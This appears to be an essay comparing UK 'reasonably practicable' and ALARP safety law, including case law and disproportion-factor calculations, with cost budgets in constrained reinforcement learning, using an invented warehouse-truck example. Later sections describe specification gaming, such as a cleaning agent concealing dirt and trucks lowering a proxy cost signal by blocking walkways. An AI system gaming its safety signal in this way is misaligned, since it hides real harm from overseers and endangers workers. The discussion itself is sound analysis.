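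A firm's ability to pay does not affect the test. HSE wants the same standard for all firms, so a measure that is reasonably practicable for a rich company is reasonably practicable for a struggling one with the same risk. The Court of Appeal explained in *R v Howe* (1999), a sentencing case that Elliott and Appleby quote, that otherwise the employees of a small firm could be at greater risk than those of a large one. Lord Justice Denning had said in a 1951 case about a window cleaner that employers who could not afford adequate safeguards should not ask people to do the work.

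Most decisions don't need a calculation because duty holders can follow good practice. HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* (2003) defines good practice as the standards of risk control that HSE has recognized as satisfying the law when properly applied. These standards may come from HSE's own guidance, standards bodies or a trade association. Approved codes of practice have a special status. If a firm on trial did not follow the relevant part of a code, the court will find it at fault unless it can show that it complied with the law in another way.

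Good practice is a minimum. A duty holder may use a different method, but has to show that the risk is no greater. Where good practice covers the whole situation, following it may be enough, because whoever wrote it has already weighed the costs and risks. The duty holder still has to ask whether anything more is reasonably practicable where the hazard could hurt many people or the situation falls partly outside the published advice. An older plant may not have to meet every standard that HSE would expect of a new one, because adding a safeguard later is often harder than designing it in. Good practice changes as technology and knowledge do.

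There is plenty of established advice on keeping vehicles away from pedestrians, but much less on how to test a trained policy. The warehouse employer could therefore rely on existing standards for the walkways, but would have to assess the policy explicitly.

A practice that everyone follows is not necessarily good practice. In *Christmas v General Cleaning Contractors*, a window cleaner was standing on a sill and holding the frame when the sash closed on his fingers and he fell. His employers said the whole trade worked this way. In the House of Lords, Lord Reid was reluctant to condemn the method altogether, but he thought the danger of a moving sash so obvious that employers ought to guard against it even if nobody in the trade did. A cleaner could test whether the sash was loose and wedge it. This was a negligence claim, not a prosecution, but HSE and ORR take the same view of industry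 custom.

Duty holders must also count any risk that a measure moves to other people. If that risk comes from the same hazard, they subtract it from the benefit. HSE gives the example of a fan that protects workers by blowing fumes outside, where the public breathes them. If the risk comes from a different hazard, they must assess it separately. For example, scaffold fans, which are platforms that catch falling objects, protect passers-by, but the scaffolders who put them up might fall. The employer must control that risk too, and should not put up the fans if the risk to scaffolders would still be greater than the risk to passers-by.

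Moving the warehouse's pallets at night would therefore help less than it first appears. The day staff would be safer, but the employer would have to subtract the trucks' added risk to night staff from that benefit.

### The disproportion factor

Analysts divide the cost of a measure by the value of its safety benefit, and they treat the cost as grossly disproportionate if this ratio exceeds a threshold called the disproportion factor. If the factor is 3, a duty holder may refuse to spend £40,000 for a benefit worth £10,000, but may not refuse to spend £25,000 for the same benefit.

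HSE says it has no algorithm for the factor. Following Tucker's remark, it believes the factor should rise with the risk, but it acknowledges that no authoritative case settles the point. A duty holder has to justify its figure in the circumstances, perhaps by looking at what others have used for similar hazards.

According to HSE, its nuclear inspectors start from rules of thumb that it put to the inquiry into the Sizewell B power station in 1987: up to 3 for workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. For pipelines, UKOPA's *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2026), a guide from the association of onshore pipeline operators, recommends a single figure of 10 unless a company has already established its own.

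Even then, a result near 10 needs further checking. In one of UKOPA's examples, which use invented figures, protective slabs over a rural pipeline come out at 10.1. UKOPA calls this borderline and tells the operator to check that its assumptions favour safety before rejecting the slabs.

### A worked calculation

The benefit side puts a monetary value on the harm avoided. The value of preventing a fatality is the sum for preventing one expected death, not the price of a particular person's life. If 100,000 people would each pay £25 to reduce their own chance of dying by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay £2.5 million, and on average one fewer of them would die.

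HSE based its value for preventing a death on the transport department's figure for road schemes, about £1 million in 2001. UKOPA has raised that in line with retail prices to about £2.5 million for 2025, and tells operators to treat it as a minimum. This unofficial industry figure may be low, because HSE's checklist already used £1,336,800 for 2003, which would be roughly £3 million after inflation.

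The checklist contains an example of a chemical plant with a 25-year life, where an explosion would kill 20 people and injure 340. The chance of an explosion is 1 in 100,000 per year. The question is how much the company should spend to eliminate it. For each kind of harm, the benefit is:

> number of people × value for each × yearly chance × years

The table gives HSE's result and the same calculation with UKOPA's £2.5 million. The checklist has no current values for injuries, so the new column assumes they have risen by the same proportion as the value for a death.

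| Harm | People | Value each, 2003 | Benefit, 2003 | Value each, updated | Benefit, updated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 20 | £1,336,800 | £6,684 | £2,500,000 | £12,500 |
| Permanent injury | 40 | £207,200 | £2,072 | £387,500 | £3,875 |
| Serious injury | 100 | £20,500 | £512 | £38,300 | £958 |
| Slight injury | 200 | £300 | £15 | £560 | £28 |
| Total | | | £9,283 | | £17,361 |

The totals are small because the plant has only a 1 in 4,000 chance of exploding in its lifetime. HSE thinks a factor above 10 is unlikely here, so in 2003 the company might have had to spend up to about £93,000. The updated ceiling is about £174,000. A measure that only halved the risk would justify half as much spending.

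HSE's example leaves out discounting, which gives less weight to costs and benefits that come later. Discounting at the 1.5% a year that HSE uses for safety benefits would lower the ceiling by about a sixth. The estimate of how often the plant explodes affects the ceiling far more, and HSE warns that such inputs may be uncertain by a factor of three or more. If explosions were three times as likely, the ceiling would be about £521,000, so a company that refused a £400,000 measure based on the original estimate would not have a convincing case.

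In the warehouse, the choice of factor could decide whether the employer must install barriers. Suppose each of the fifty workers has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of a fatal accident with a truck, and that barriers costing £40,000 would halve this risk for ten years. The barriers would avoid 0.0025 expected deaths, worth £6,250 at UKOPA's value. With a factor of 3, the employer would have to spend at most £18,750 and could refuse the barriers. With a factor of 10, the limit would be £62,500 and the employer would have to install them. Counting injuries would raise both limits.

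But the employer could not justify its refusal with this sum alone. HSE says a cost-benefit analysis on its own is not an ALARP case, and ORR says it should not be the only argument. The analysis cannot override a specific statutory duty, or justify an intolerable risk or plainly poor engineering. Nor can it justify rejecting relevant good practice unless the alternative is unequivocally at least as effective. If barriers are good practice where trucks and pedestrians share an aisle, the employer has to install them or provide at least equal protection, whatever the sum comes to. The sum also covers only the measures that someone thought to include.

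It can also give different answers for the same measure. UKOPA has another invented example, of a suburban pipeline, with these figures:

| Option | Yearly cost | Expected casualties per 10,000 years | Ratio of cost to benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present situation | | 4.41 | |
| Extra patrols | £2,700 | 1.77 | 4.1 |
| Protective slabs | £3,125 | 0.77 | 3.4 |

Both measures pass at a factor of 10, so HSE's rule requires at least the slabs, which leave less risk than the patrols. Whether the operator must also pay for the patrols is harder to settle. If patrols removed the same share of the risk with or without the slabs, the two together would have a ratio of about 6 against the present situation and would pass. Weighed as an addition to the slabs, the patrols would have a ratio of about 23 and fail. HSE's instruction to compare every option with the present situation favors doing both.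 An operator could reply that the patrols' share of the combined cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk they would remove.

### The conflict with ordinary cost-benefit analysis

An economist would object that the factor should be 1, because conventional social cost-benefit analysis recommends a safety improvement only if it costs no more than its benefits are worth. Some regulators read ALARP as requiring the improvement even when it costs substantially more. Jones-Lee and Aven (2011), in *ALARP*, try to resolve this apparent conflict.

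Applying a factor of 10 to a value of £2.5 million has the same effect as valuing each death avoided at £25 million in an ordinary analysis. If a road scheme can save a life for £2.5 million, the most an employer would have to spend to prevent one death could save ten people on the roads. Elliott and Appleby conclude that the law should drop "gross" because it may force firms into irrational and uncompetitive spending.

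HSE's main answer is that estimates of rare accidents are imprecise, and that the bias towards safety partly compensates. This is not enough by itself, because estimates can be wrong in either direction and HSE already asks duty holders to test how far their results depend on the inputs. The answer is stronger if the errors tend to be in one direction, which seems likely when the firm that would pay for a measure also estimates its cost and effect.

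HSE also gives extra weight to accidents that kill many people at once. Multiplying deaths by a fixed value leaves out this weight, so a higher factor can correct for it. But that does not explain a factor of 3 for a risk to one worker at a time.

A better reason for the factor is that ordinary cost-benefit analysis adds up gains and losses without regard to who gets them. If the warehouse employer doesn't install barriers, it keeps the money and the pickers bear the risk. The £40,000 also wouldn't go to a road scheme if a court let the employer keep it, so for a private firm the comparison with lives saved elsewhere is mostly hypothetical.

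The trade-off between safety spending and other ways of saving lives is less hypothetical for a public body. A hospital that spends £25 million to avoid one expected death among its staff has that much less for patients, and treating them might save more lives. Elliott and Appleby would let the available budget set the threshold for such bodies. They acknowledge that under *Howe* a hospital has to meet the same standard as any other employer.

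## Judging the duty by what was known at the time

The comparison between risk and sacrifice depends on what could be known at the time. In *Marshall v Gotham*, a mine roof fell because of slickenside, a rare geological condition that nobody had any means of detecting beforehand. Lord Mance discussed the case in the UK Supreme Court's *Baker v Quantum Clothing Group Limited* (2011), noting that the mine owner only had to do what seemed necessary on the best assessment anyone could make just before the fall.

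A court therefore asks what the employer knew or ought to have known about the risk on that date, and what it could practicably have done by then. A technique invented afterwards does not count against the employer, and neither does a danger that no reasonable employer would have found. Ignorance is a weaker excuse when the employer could have found the facts, because employers have to keep reasonably up to date as knowledge develops.

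### Foreseeability as likelihood

In *Austin Rover Group Ltd v Her Majesty's Inspector of Factories* (1990), Lord Goff said in the House of Lords that an employer trying to prove that it could not reasonably have eliminated a risk may rely on how likely the risk was to occur. The court weighs the foreseeable likelihood against the cost and difficulty of the precaution. If nobody at the time could have judged the chance of an accident to be more than negligible, even a modest cost may be grossly disproportionate.

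CMS reports that the Court of Appeal adopted this approach for prosecutions under the 1974 Act in *R v HTM*, the case of the two men who died moving equipment near power lines. Defendants could then include likelihood in their case to the jury. This might not have helped the company much, because anyone who compared the height of the equipment with that of the cables could have foreseen the danger. According to *"Reasonably practicable" clause flouts the framework directive*, an article from the European trade unions' research institute, ETUI-REHS, the men were moving a lighting tower that extended to 9.1 metres, and the cables were 7.5 metres above the ground.

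Foresight also matters earlier in a trial, when the prosecution must prove that a risk existed. In *Chargot*, Lord Hope said the Act is aimed at material risks, which "any reasonable person would appreciate and take steps to guard against".

### The noise in the knitting factories

*Baker* shows how much can depend on the choice of date. Mrs Baker started work in a Nottinghamshire knitting factory in 1971, aged fifteen. For eighteen years the machines exposed her to about 85 decibels, averaged over an eight-hour day, and she lost a little of her hearing. A government code of practice issued in 1972 set the limit at 90 decibels. Sound energy doubles with every 3 decibels, so 90 decibels carries about three times the energy of 85.

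The code included a warning that its limits might not protect everyone, since some people's hearing is more easily damaged. In 1976 a British Standard gave a method for estimating how many people a given level would harm. In 1982 the European Commission proposed protection at 85 decibels and above, but it withdrew the proposal two years later, after industry objected. A milder directive followed in 1986, and the government consulted on it in 1987. From 1 January 1990, British employers had to offer ear protectors to workers likely to be exposed to more than 85 decibels.

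The courts disagreed about when employers should have acted without waiting for that law:

| Court | When firms with average knowledge were first in breach | When Courtaulds and Pretty Polly were first in breach |
|---|---|---|
| Trial judge | 1 January 1990 | Start of 1985 |
| Court of Appeal, for negligence | January 1988 | Late 1983 |
| Court of Appeal, under the Factories Act | January 1978 | January 1978 |
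| Supreme Court | 1 January 1990 | Start of 1985 |

The Court of Appeal dated liability from 1978. It treated safety as a fixed fact, so if 85 decibels deafened a worker, her workplace was unsafe for her, whatever people thought at the time. The employer's knowledge mattered only in deciding what it could practicably do about the noise. By early 1977 an employer could have used the British Standard to work out the risk, and the court allowed another six to nine months for buying ear protectors.

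Lord Mance rejected this. "There is no such thing as an unchanging concept of safety," he wrote, and a court that assumed one would be applying the views current at the time of the trial. Lord Saville thought the case against the employers relied significantly on hindsight. With Lord Dyson, they formed a majority of three to two. They held that an average firm could rely on the code until the late 1980s, and they accepted the trial judge's allowance of two more years to put protection in place.

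Courtaulds and Pretty Polly, which belonged to large groups, were held liable earlier than other firms because they knew more. By early 1983 their managers understood that noise between 85 and 90 decibels would damage some workers' hearing. Courtaulds had lobbied against the European proposal because of its cost, without claiming that the noise was harmless. The trial judge admitted that it was unattractive to hold such firms liable five years before "those who wallow in relative ignorance". Lord Mance would have removed the difference, since the two companies had discovered no new facts and had only taken a stricter view of the facts everyone had, but Lord Dyson and Lord Saville kept it.

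The ruling gives employers a reason not to study their near misses, because an employer that does may have to act sooner than one that doesn't. The rule that employers must keep up with developing knowledge only partly offsets this, because it requires them to know what a reasonable employer would know, and a diligent firm may know more.

Lord Kerr, who dissented along with Lord Clarke, thought that the average firms should have lost too. The code they relied on for its limit had also put them on notice that some of their workers would still lose hearing. The trial judge had found that cost was never a good reason not to offer protectors below 90 decibels. One of the employers' expert witnesses agreed that his advice to industry had addressed how to comply with the code rather than how to avoid foreseeable harm to the workforce, which Lord Kerr considered the obvious question.

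*Baker* gives more support than most other cases to the view that meeting a numeric limit can discharge the duty. Three judges accepted that a firm which stayed below a number had done enough, even though the number was known to leave some people at risk. But an expert committee had chosen that number, the government had published it, and inspectors worked to it. Lord Dyson added that a code may give no protection if heavy lobbying has lowered its standards or if it has fallen behind the science. The warehouse supplier picked its own budget *d*, and no outside body has ever examined it. *Baker* was also a civil claim, not a prosecution.

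### Evidence that turns up later

A court may still use evidence that did not exist on the date in question. In April 2013 an inspector visited a Chevron installation in the North Sea and decided that corrosion had made the stairs and gratings around the helideck dangerous. He served a prohibition notice, which orders a firm to stop an activity that the inspector believes risks serious injury. That July, Chevron had the metal removed and tested. Every piece passed the British Standard strength test except one panel, which an inspector had hit with a fire axe to see how corroded it was.

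Chevron appealed against the notice and wanted to rely on the tests. The inspector objected that the tribunal should consider only what he had known, or could reasonably have known, when he served it. All five UK Supreme Court judges sided with Chevron in *HM Inspector of Health and Safety v Chevron North Sea Limited* (2018). Lady Black said that the tribunal had to decide whether the metal was dangerous in April 2013, and that it could use any evidence that helped, whenever it was obtained.

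She said that cancelling the notice implied no criticism of the inspector, since inspectors often have to act urgently and without full information. A firm still cannot ignore a notice it expects to overturn, because breaching one is a crime even if a tribunal later cancels it.

The ruling covers appeals against notices, and the judges did not have to decide what an employer ought to have known. Their distinction between a past state of affairs and a past state of knowledge is still useful in a prosecution. A laboratory test in July can show how strong a staircase was in April, but it is much weaker evidence that anybody should have known this at the time.

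### A duty that continues

The duty continues after a good decision has been made. HSE's reasons why good practice changes include new technology and knowledge, cheaper controls, changes in management and a change in how much risk people accept. When a standard rises, a duty holder should examine its existing plant and bring it up to the new standard if that is reasonably practicable.

A safeguard that is reasonably practicable in a new plant may not be in an old one. It can be harder to add later, the installation work can be dangerous, and an old plant has fewer years left in which the safeguard could prevent an accident.

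The effect of remaining life is easy to calculate with the invented figures already used for the warehouse barriers, on which halving the risk of a fatal truck accident is worth £625 a year. Suppose that better sensors for the whole fleet would halve it and would cost £20,000, and that a disproportion factor of 10 applies. Leaving injuries aside, the sums are:

| Years the trucks have left | Benefit | Most the employer must spend | Sensors at £20,000 | Sensors at £10,000 |
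|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | £6,250 | £62,500 | Required | Required |
| 2 | £1,250 | £12,500 | May refuse | Required |

An employer that properly refused the sensors at £20,000 would have to reconsider when the price fell to £10,000. The earlier refusal would not be a defence, because it was based on the old price. An employer that should have bought sensors when the trucks were new could not excuse the years without them because the trucks are now nearly worn out.

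HSE also allows a duty holder to relax or replace a measure after a review if circumstances have changed, provided that the risk is still as low as reasonably practicable.

By contrast, the truck policy reflects the hazards, weights and budget that the supplier's engineers chose before training, until someone retrains it. Some agents keep learning while in use, but from the same cost signal. Such an agent may get better at avoiding whatever the signal counts, but it will not begin to count a new hazard because a safety bulletin has described one. Frequent retraining would narrow the gap, as long as someone reads the bulletin and changes the signal first.

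### The trucks in February, April and July

Suppose the supplier finishes training in January and the trucks start work at once. In March, the supplier warns its customers that the sensors sometimes miss a person in wet reflective clothing. In June, it releases a fix. The employer does nothing in response, and one day a truck hits a picker who has just come in from a rainy loading bay.

The policy is the same throughout, but the employer's legal position depends on the month, because the duty is judged by what was known at the time. In simulation the policy stays within its budget, and a log of the cost signal from the aisles might look equally good. If the log depends on the trucks' own sensors, a truck that fails to detect the picker will also fail to record that it passed too close.

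The employer's defence is strongest if the accident happened in February. The prosecution could use the March warning and later tests to show that the weakness already existed, but the employer could reply that nobody had reported it. That reply would be stronger if the employer had tested the trucks properly in its own aisles. Wet jackets are common in British loading bays, and a jury might think that somebody should have tested one. The supplier would have a weaker defence than the employer, because section 6 requires designers to do the research needed to discover risks.

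The parties could also dispute which risk the employer needed to foresee. The employer's lawyers would define it narrowly, as a sensor failing to detect wet reflective clothing. The prosecution would define it as a truck hitting a person, which everybody could foresee in February. The broader definition seems closer to *Chargot*, where the convictions stood although nobody established why the dumper truck tipped over. A barrier would have protected the picker whatever the sensors did. Even in February, then, the employer would need a good reason for having no barriers, and the sensors' hidden weakness would not be one.

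By April the employer either knew about the weakness or ought to have known, having left the warning unread. No fix existed yet, but the employer could have slowed the trucks, handed out dry vests at the bay door, kept people out of the aisles in wet weather, gone back to human drivers or stopped the trucks altogether. Someone with authority over the site would have had to order most of these measures, since the policy could not.

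The two years that the courts allowed in *Baker* would not help the employer, because they covered a whole program of protection and instruction against harm that builds up over decades. Lowering a speed limit takes an afternoon. The employer changed nothing, so it is very probably in breach. It might well not have been in breach if it had taken sensible interim precautions and the accident had happened anyway.

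By July the fix has been available for about a month, and an employer that has neither installed it nor taken other precautions seems to have no defence. A short delay could be reasonable, because a retrained policy may behave differently in other situations and the employer ought to test it in a closed aisle first. The interim precautions would have to stay in place until the test was finished. The employer could then consider whether the trucks can safely return to full speed.

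### AI as a measure the duty may require

In that example the new measure repairs an AI system the employer already has. In a 2026 Mondaq article for Australian companies, lawyers ask whether a firm without such a system could be obliged to get one. The Australian version of the duty requires employers to consider what controls are available and suitable. The lawyers argue that the standard will rise as AI safety tools become established, until failing to use one may be a breach.

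Their best evidence is a safety alert from Queensland's mining regulator. After a serious accident involving a shuttle car, a vehicle that carries coal underground, the regulator called on mine executives to evaluate further engineering controls, particularly AI or infrared camera systems. They also quote Safe Work Australia, the national policy body, on the "significant potential" of digital tools to detect risks as they arise.

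This supports a modest version of the argument. The regulator asked executives to evaluate cameras, and an employer already has to consider any promising measure. The lawyers report that 46% of Australian businesses are adopting new technologies, including AI, but this figure doesn't show how many use AI for safety. They say only that such a point "may come".

They also give reasons why a particular tool might not be required. A company officer has to be able to check that a fatigue monitor or hazard detector works, and traditional audit methods may not be enough. Tools that watch workers or assign their work can also harm them, through excessive monitoring and loss of control over the job. New South Wales is changing its law to make employers responsible for the health and safety risks of using digital systems to allocate work. A British employer would have to treat such harm as a separate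 hazard and control it.

*Marshall v Gotham* suggests another limit. Lord Reid did not require the mine owner to prop the roof, partly because props would have offered incomplete protection and a false sense of security. A camera that warns drivers about pedestrians could have the same fault if it misses some of them and the pickers stop looking.

In principle the argument works in Britain too, because HSE accepts that new technology can make a higher standard reasonably practicable. The first firm to hear of a new tool is probably safe to wait, since judges are slow to blame an employer for not "ploughing a lone furrow". A firm that has tested the tool is closer to Courtaulds' position. If the warehouse employer tried a camera system for three months, saw dangerous passes fall by half and then took the cameras down, it would have trouble explaining that decision to a jury.

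## What a numeric safety limit does inside an optimizer

Warnings that arrive after training do not change the budget *d*, which acts as an allowance during training. If more danger would earn more reward, the best policy uses the whole allowance. Below the limit, training provides no incentive to reduce danger further.

### Why the policy uses up the budget

Let *R*(π) be the expected total reward of a policy π, and *C*(π) its expected total cost. These are the two sums in the constrained problem, which asks for the largest *R*(π) with *C*(π) no higher than *d*. The Lagrangian puts them in one formula:

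> *L*(π, λ) = *R*(π) − λ × (*C*(π) − *d*), with λ ≥ 0

Here λ is the Lagrange multiplier. Training looks for the policy that makes *L* as large as possible, while λ moves to make *L* as small as possible. There are three cases:

1. If a policy is over budget, the bracket is positive. Raising λ can push *L* down without limit, so the policy cannot win.
2. If a policy is under budget, the bracket is negative, and any λ above zero would raise *L*. The lowest *L* therefore comes at λ = 0, where *L* is just the reward.
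3. If a policy is exactly on budget, the bracket is zero and λ makes no difference.

The solution is the policy with the most reward among those within budget, as in the original problem. The cases also show that, at this solution, either λ is zero or the policy uses the whole budget, a condition called complementary slackness.

The best policy within the budget uses all of it when the limit is binding, meaning that some policy over the budget would earn more reward than any policy within it. Suppose the best policy left some of the budget unused. Before each run, the operator could choose at random between that policy and the more dangerous, more rewarding one, with a small probability of choosing the latter. If that probability were small enough, the average cost would still be within *d* and the average reward would be higher, so the original policy could not have been the best. The best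 policy sometimes uses the full budget by mixing policies in this way. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) also notes that a policy may need a random blend of actions to meet its limits exactly.

### The price nobody chose

With λ fixed at its value for the solution, the best policy is the one with the largest *R*(π) − λ × *C*(π), as if training subtracted λ from the reward for every unit of cost. A rival policy with slightly more expected cost can gain at most λ times the difference in extra reward, because otherwise it would score higher than the best policy on this formula. So λ measures how much reward each extra unit of allowed cost would add if the limit were raised slightly.

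Engineers choose the reward, the cost signal, the action set and the limit *d*. Together these determine the Lagrange multiplier, which is how much reward is lost for each unit of cost reduced. Engineers could in principle choose the multiplier first and work back to the limit that produces it, but they would need to know the whole trade-off between reward and cost, which takes a lot of computation to measure. In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) measured it for eight simulated robot tasks by training 25 policies per task, each with a different fixed multiplier, and repeating each ten times. The slope of the resulting curve, which gives the multiplier for each limit, differed between tasks and between limits within one task. They also remark that practitioners often set the limit to an arbitrary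 value.

Most training methods find λ by adjusting it as they go:

> new λ = old λ + η × (measured cost − *d*), or zero if that comes out negative

The step size η sets how fast the penalty weight λ changes. λ rises while the policy's average cost is over the limit and falls while the cost is under it, until λ reaches zero or the cost rises to the limit. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the exact solution for a fixed policy, in which λ stays at zero as long as the average cost is within the limit.

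Spoor and colleagues repeat an observation from a 2019 benchmark paper by Ray, Achiam and Amodei that once a system satisfies a safety threshold, further improvements typically make it no safer. That may be true of the load on a bridge, but in a warehouse, halving the risk of death halves the expected deaths even if the risk is already below the threshold. A cost budget is designed for cases like the bridge, whereas the ALARP duty starts from the premise that reducing risk below a threshold still prevents harm.

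Spoor and colleagues used the update rule above to train policies for each of the eight tasks at two different limits. All sixteen average costs ended between 78% and 111% of the limit, and four were slightly over it.

One of the eight tasks uses a simulated one-legged robot, the Hopper, which earns reward for moving forward and one unit of cost for every time step it spends above a speed limit. With a budget of 25, its average cost was 24.5 and its average reward 1,682.5. With a budget of 400, its cost was nearly fifteen times as high, at 357.8, but its reward was almost the same, at 1,682.9. Better training might have earned more reward from the extra speeding, since training with a fixed multiplier reached a reward of about 1,980, although at a cost slightly over 400. But nothing in training pushed the robot to cut speeding that earned no extra reward, because the cost was within budget.

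### Three speeds and a cap

The price is easier to see in an example with money and deaths. Suppose a warehouse of fifty people can run its trucks at three speeds. This warehouse is more dangerous than the one in the earlier barrier calculation, and the figures are invented.

| Speed | Value of the work per year | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | £1.00m | 0.001 |
| Medium | £1.10m | 0.004 |
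| Fast | £1.16m | 0.010 |

The supplier caps expected deaths at 0.005 a year. Spread evenly over fifty people, that is 1 in 10,000 each, a tenth of HSE's upper limit for workers. Medium speed, at 0.004 expected deaths a year, is within the cap, but fast, at 0.010, exceeds it. The best policy is to run fast a sixth of the time, for example on one shift in six, and at medium speed otherwise. Its expected deaths are (5 × 0.004 + 0.010) ÷ 6 = 0.005 a year, exactly the cap, and its value is £1.11m.

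Moving from medium to fast earns another £60,000 and adds 0.006 expected deaths, so the price is £60,000 ÷ 0.006, or £10m per death. At that price, medium and fast are each worth £1.06m after the charge, so the cap alone determines the mixture. If the supplier raised the cap to 0.006, the best policy would earn another £10,000.

The price depends heavily on the cap. The last column divides it by a value of preventing a fatality of £2m, which turns it into a disproportion factor. (The £2m is a round number. The pipeline operators' £2.5m would not change any decision in the example.)

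| Cap | Best policy | Value | Price per death | Equivalent factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | Two parts slow, one part medium | £1.033m | £33.3m | 16.7 |
| 0.005 | Five parts medium, one part fast | £1.11m | £10m | 5 |
| 0.012 | Fast all the time | £1.16m | Zero | 0 |

In this example, the supplier settled on a factor of 5 that nobody had proposed or justified. This would be harder to notice in a real system, where the reward might be in pallets and the cost signal in close approaches. The multiplier would then be in pallets per close approach, and comparing it with HSE's figures would take further work.

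### A fixed penalty instead of a cap

Instead of using a cap, engineers could subtract a fixed penalty from the policy's objective for each expected death. If they value a life at £2m, a factor of 3 makes the penalty £6m. Slow is then worth £0.994m, medium £1.076m and fast £1.100m, so the policy picks fast. A factor of 10 makes the penalty £20m. The three speeds are then worth £0.980m, £1.020m and £0.960m, so the policy picks medium.

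For this choice, the penalty gives the same answer as the ALARP calculation. Slowing from fast to medium costs £60,000 and averts deaths valued at £12,000, a ratio of 5. An employer could refuse to slow down if the disproportion factor were 3, but not if it were 10. A penalty also counts any risk above zero against the policy, whereas the multiplier on a cap falls to zero once the policy's risk is below the cap. In these respects a penalty resembles the legal test more than a cap does.

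Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue against fixed penalties where a requirement is not negotiable. A penalty sets the rate at which harm is traded against other goals, but not the resulting level of harm. There may also be levels that no penalty singles out. In the warehouse, the optimizer chooses fast at any price below £10m and medium at any price between £10m and £33.3m, and no price singles out the five-to-one mixture.

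Ramirez and colleagues demonstrate the difficulty of choosing a penalty weight on a small classification task in which the average predicted probability of one class had to be at least 70%. None of the twenty weights they tried, spread over six orders of magnitude, hit the target. A Lagrangian method hit it with fifteen of twenty step sizes from the same grid. They concede that a finer search might have found a suitable weight.

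Their argument about accountability matters more for safety law. Others can check and contest a stated limit, and relaxing it is a visible change. Lowering a penalty weight also relaxes the requirement, but it can look like routine tuning. An inspector would therefore find a stated limit easier to audit than a penalty weight.

But Ramirez and colleagues accept that a penalty suits a quantity with no clear threshold. The ALARP duty has no clear threshold below HSE's upper line, so a penalty suits it there, although a cap could represent the line itself.

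### The barrier

Now suppose the employer could fit barriers that cost £20,000 a year and remove 90% of the risk at any speed. With the trucks at medium speed, the barriers would avert 0.0036 expected deaths a year, worth £7,200. The cost is 2.8 times the benefit, so the employer has to fit them whether the factor is 3 or 10.

Training never finds the barriers because the policy can only drive trucks at one of three speeds. A different cap or penalty would only change which speed comes out best. The barriers are a good investment even apart from the law. With them in place, running fast is worth £1.16m − £0.02m = £1.14m, which is £30,000 more than the best policy under the cap, at a fifth of the risk.

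An engineer could add the barriers to the simulator as an option and let the search compare layouts, and the search would pick the barriers immediately. But someone would first have to think of barriers, estimate their cost and judge how much risk they remove. The same is true of a one-way system or a different picking rota.

A very tight cap could at least prompt people to investigate. If the supplier had set it at 0.0005, no speed would have met it and λ would have kept rising. Ramirez and colleagues note that a multiplier that never stops growing often means the limit cannot be met, and call this a useful diagnostic. λ gives no such warning when the policy can comfortably meet the cap.

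### Speeding up behind the barrier

Once the barriers are up, the trucks are in a different environment, so the supplier retrains the policy with the same cap.

| Speed, with barriers | Value after paying for them | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | £0.98m | 0.0001 |
| Medium | £1.08m | 0.0004 |
| Fast | £1.14m | 0.0010 |

The risk at every speed is now far below 0.005. The cap is no longer binding, so its price is zero and the policy always chooses fast. The risk is 0.001, whereas the employer might have expected 0.0004 from fitting barriers to medium-speed trucks. A penalty of £6m or £20m per death would have the same effect, since fast would still be the best choice.

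Part of the safety benefit has gone into faster work. The risk is still much lower than the 0.005 before the barriers, and it may be lawful. Slowing from fast to medium would lose the employer £60,000 a year, which HSE lets it count as a cost, and would prevent 0.0006 expected deaths, worth £1,200. The ratio of cost to benefit is 50. Slowing all the way down would cost £160,000 for a benefit of £1,800, a ratio of 89. The first ratio would fall below 10 only if the true risk were more than five times the estimate. By this calculation, the cost of slowing down again would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

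The starting point could complicate this. If the trucks ran at medium speed before, medium speed with barriers passes the test against that starting point. It also leaves less risk than fast speed with barriers, so HSE's rule of taking the safest option would favor it. An inspector could also object that keeping the old speed takes nothing away from the employer.

Oil & Gas UK's *Guidance on Risk Related Decision Making* (2014) supports both sides. It rejects what the industry calls reverse ALARP, in which a firm uses a cost-benefit calculation to justify not restoring a safeguard it used to have. It makes an exception if the original reason for the safeguard has changed, for instance because the hazard has gone, but the barriers in the warehouse example remove only most of the hazard. The guidance also accepts that taking one measure can make a second one no longer reasonably practicable.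 In the warehouse, either measure can have this effect on the other. If the trucks had been running slowly to begin with, the barriers would have cost 11 times their benefit and the employer could have refused them.

At 50 to 1, the employer would probably win the argument, but it would have to make it, with figures, before letting the trucks speed up. If it just installs the retrained policy, the trucks will go faster without anyone having considered whether they should.

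### A signal that stands for harm

So far the cap has applied to deaths. In practice it applies to a cost signal, which a policy can lower without reducing harm. In the warehouse, the signal rises when a truck passes someone too close and too fast. A truck can keep the signal low by parking across a walkway, but pickers then have to squeeze between the racks and may be in more danger.

Engineers can define a cost for each trick they know about. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) does this for a simulated cleaning agent that could raise its score by concealing dirt, or by picking dirt up and never delivering it. The cost signal covers only those two behaviors, so it would not penalize a third trick that the engineers had not foreseen.

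The signal can also miss a hazard. Some training methods learn a model of the world, including its costs, and improve the policy inside that model. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) gives an example with two actions and a cost budget of zero. The safe action has no reward and no cost, and the unsafe one has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. The harmful event is rare and does not appear in the model's data, so the model predicts zero cost for both actions. Real-world feedback registers the violation, and the multiplier keeps growing. But it multiplies a predicted cost of zero, so the policy keeps choosing the unsafe action for its higher reward.

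This is a worked example, not an experiment, and it assumes the worst case, in which the model misses the event entirely. Milder errors may be common. A learning system's estimates of each action's future safety cost are noisy. According to *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026), when the policy is over its limit, some methods update those estimates using the next action with the lowest estimated cost. The lowest of several noisy estimates tends to be too low, so a rewarding but dangerous action can look safe.

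### Safe on average

Even with an accurate signal, the limit applies to an average. The benchmark *CRAX* (2026) counts a policy as safe when its average cost over 128 test episodes is below 25. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) describes a policy that incurs no cost in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in each of the other ten. Its average cost is 10, which is within a limit of 25, but one episode in ten has a cost four times that limit.

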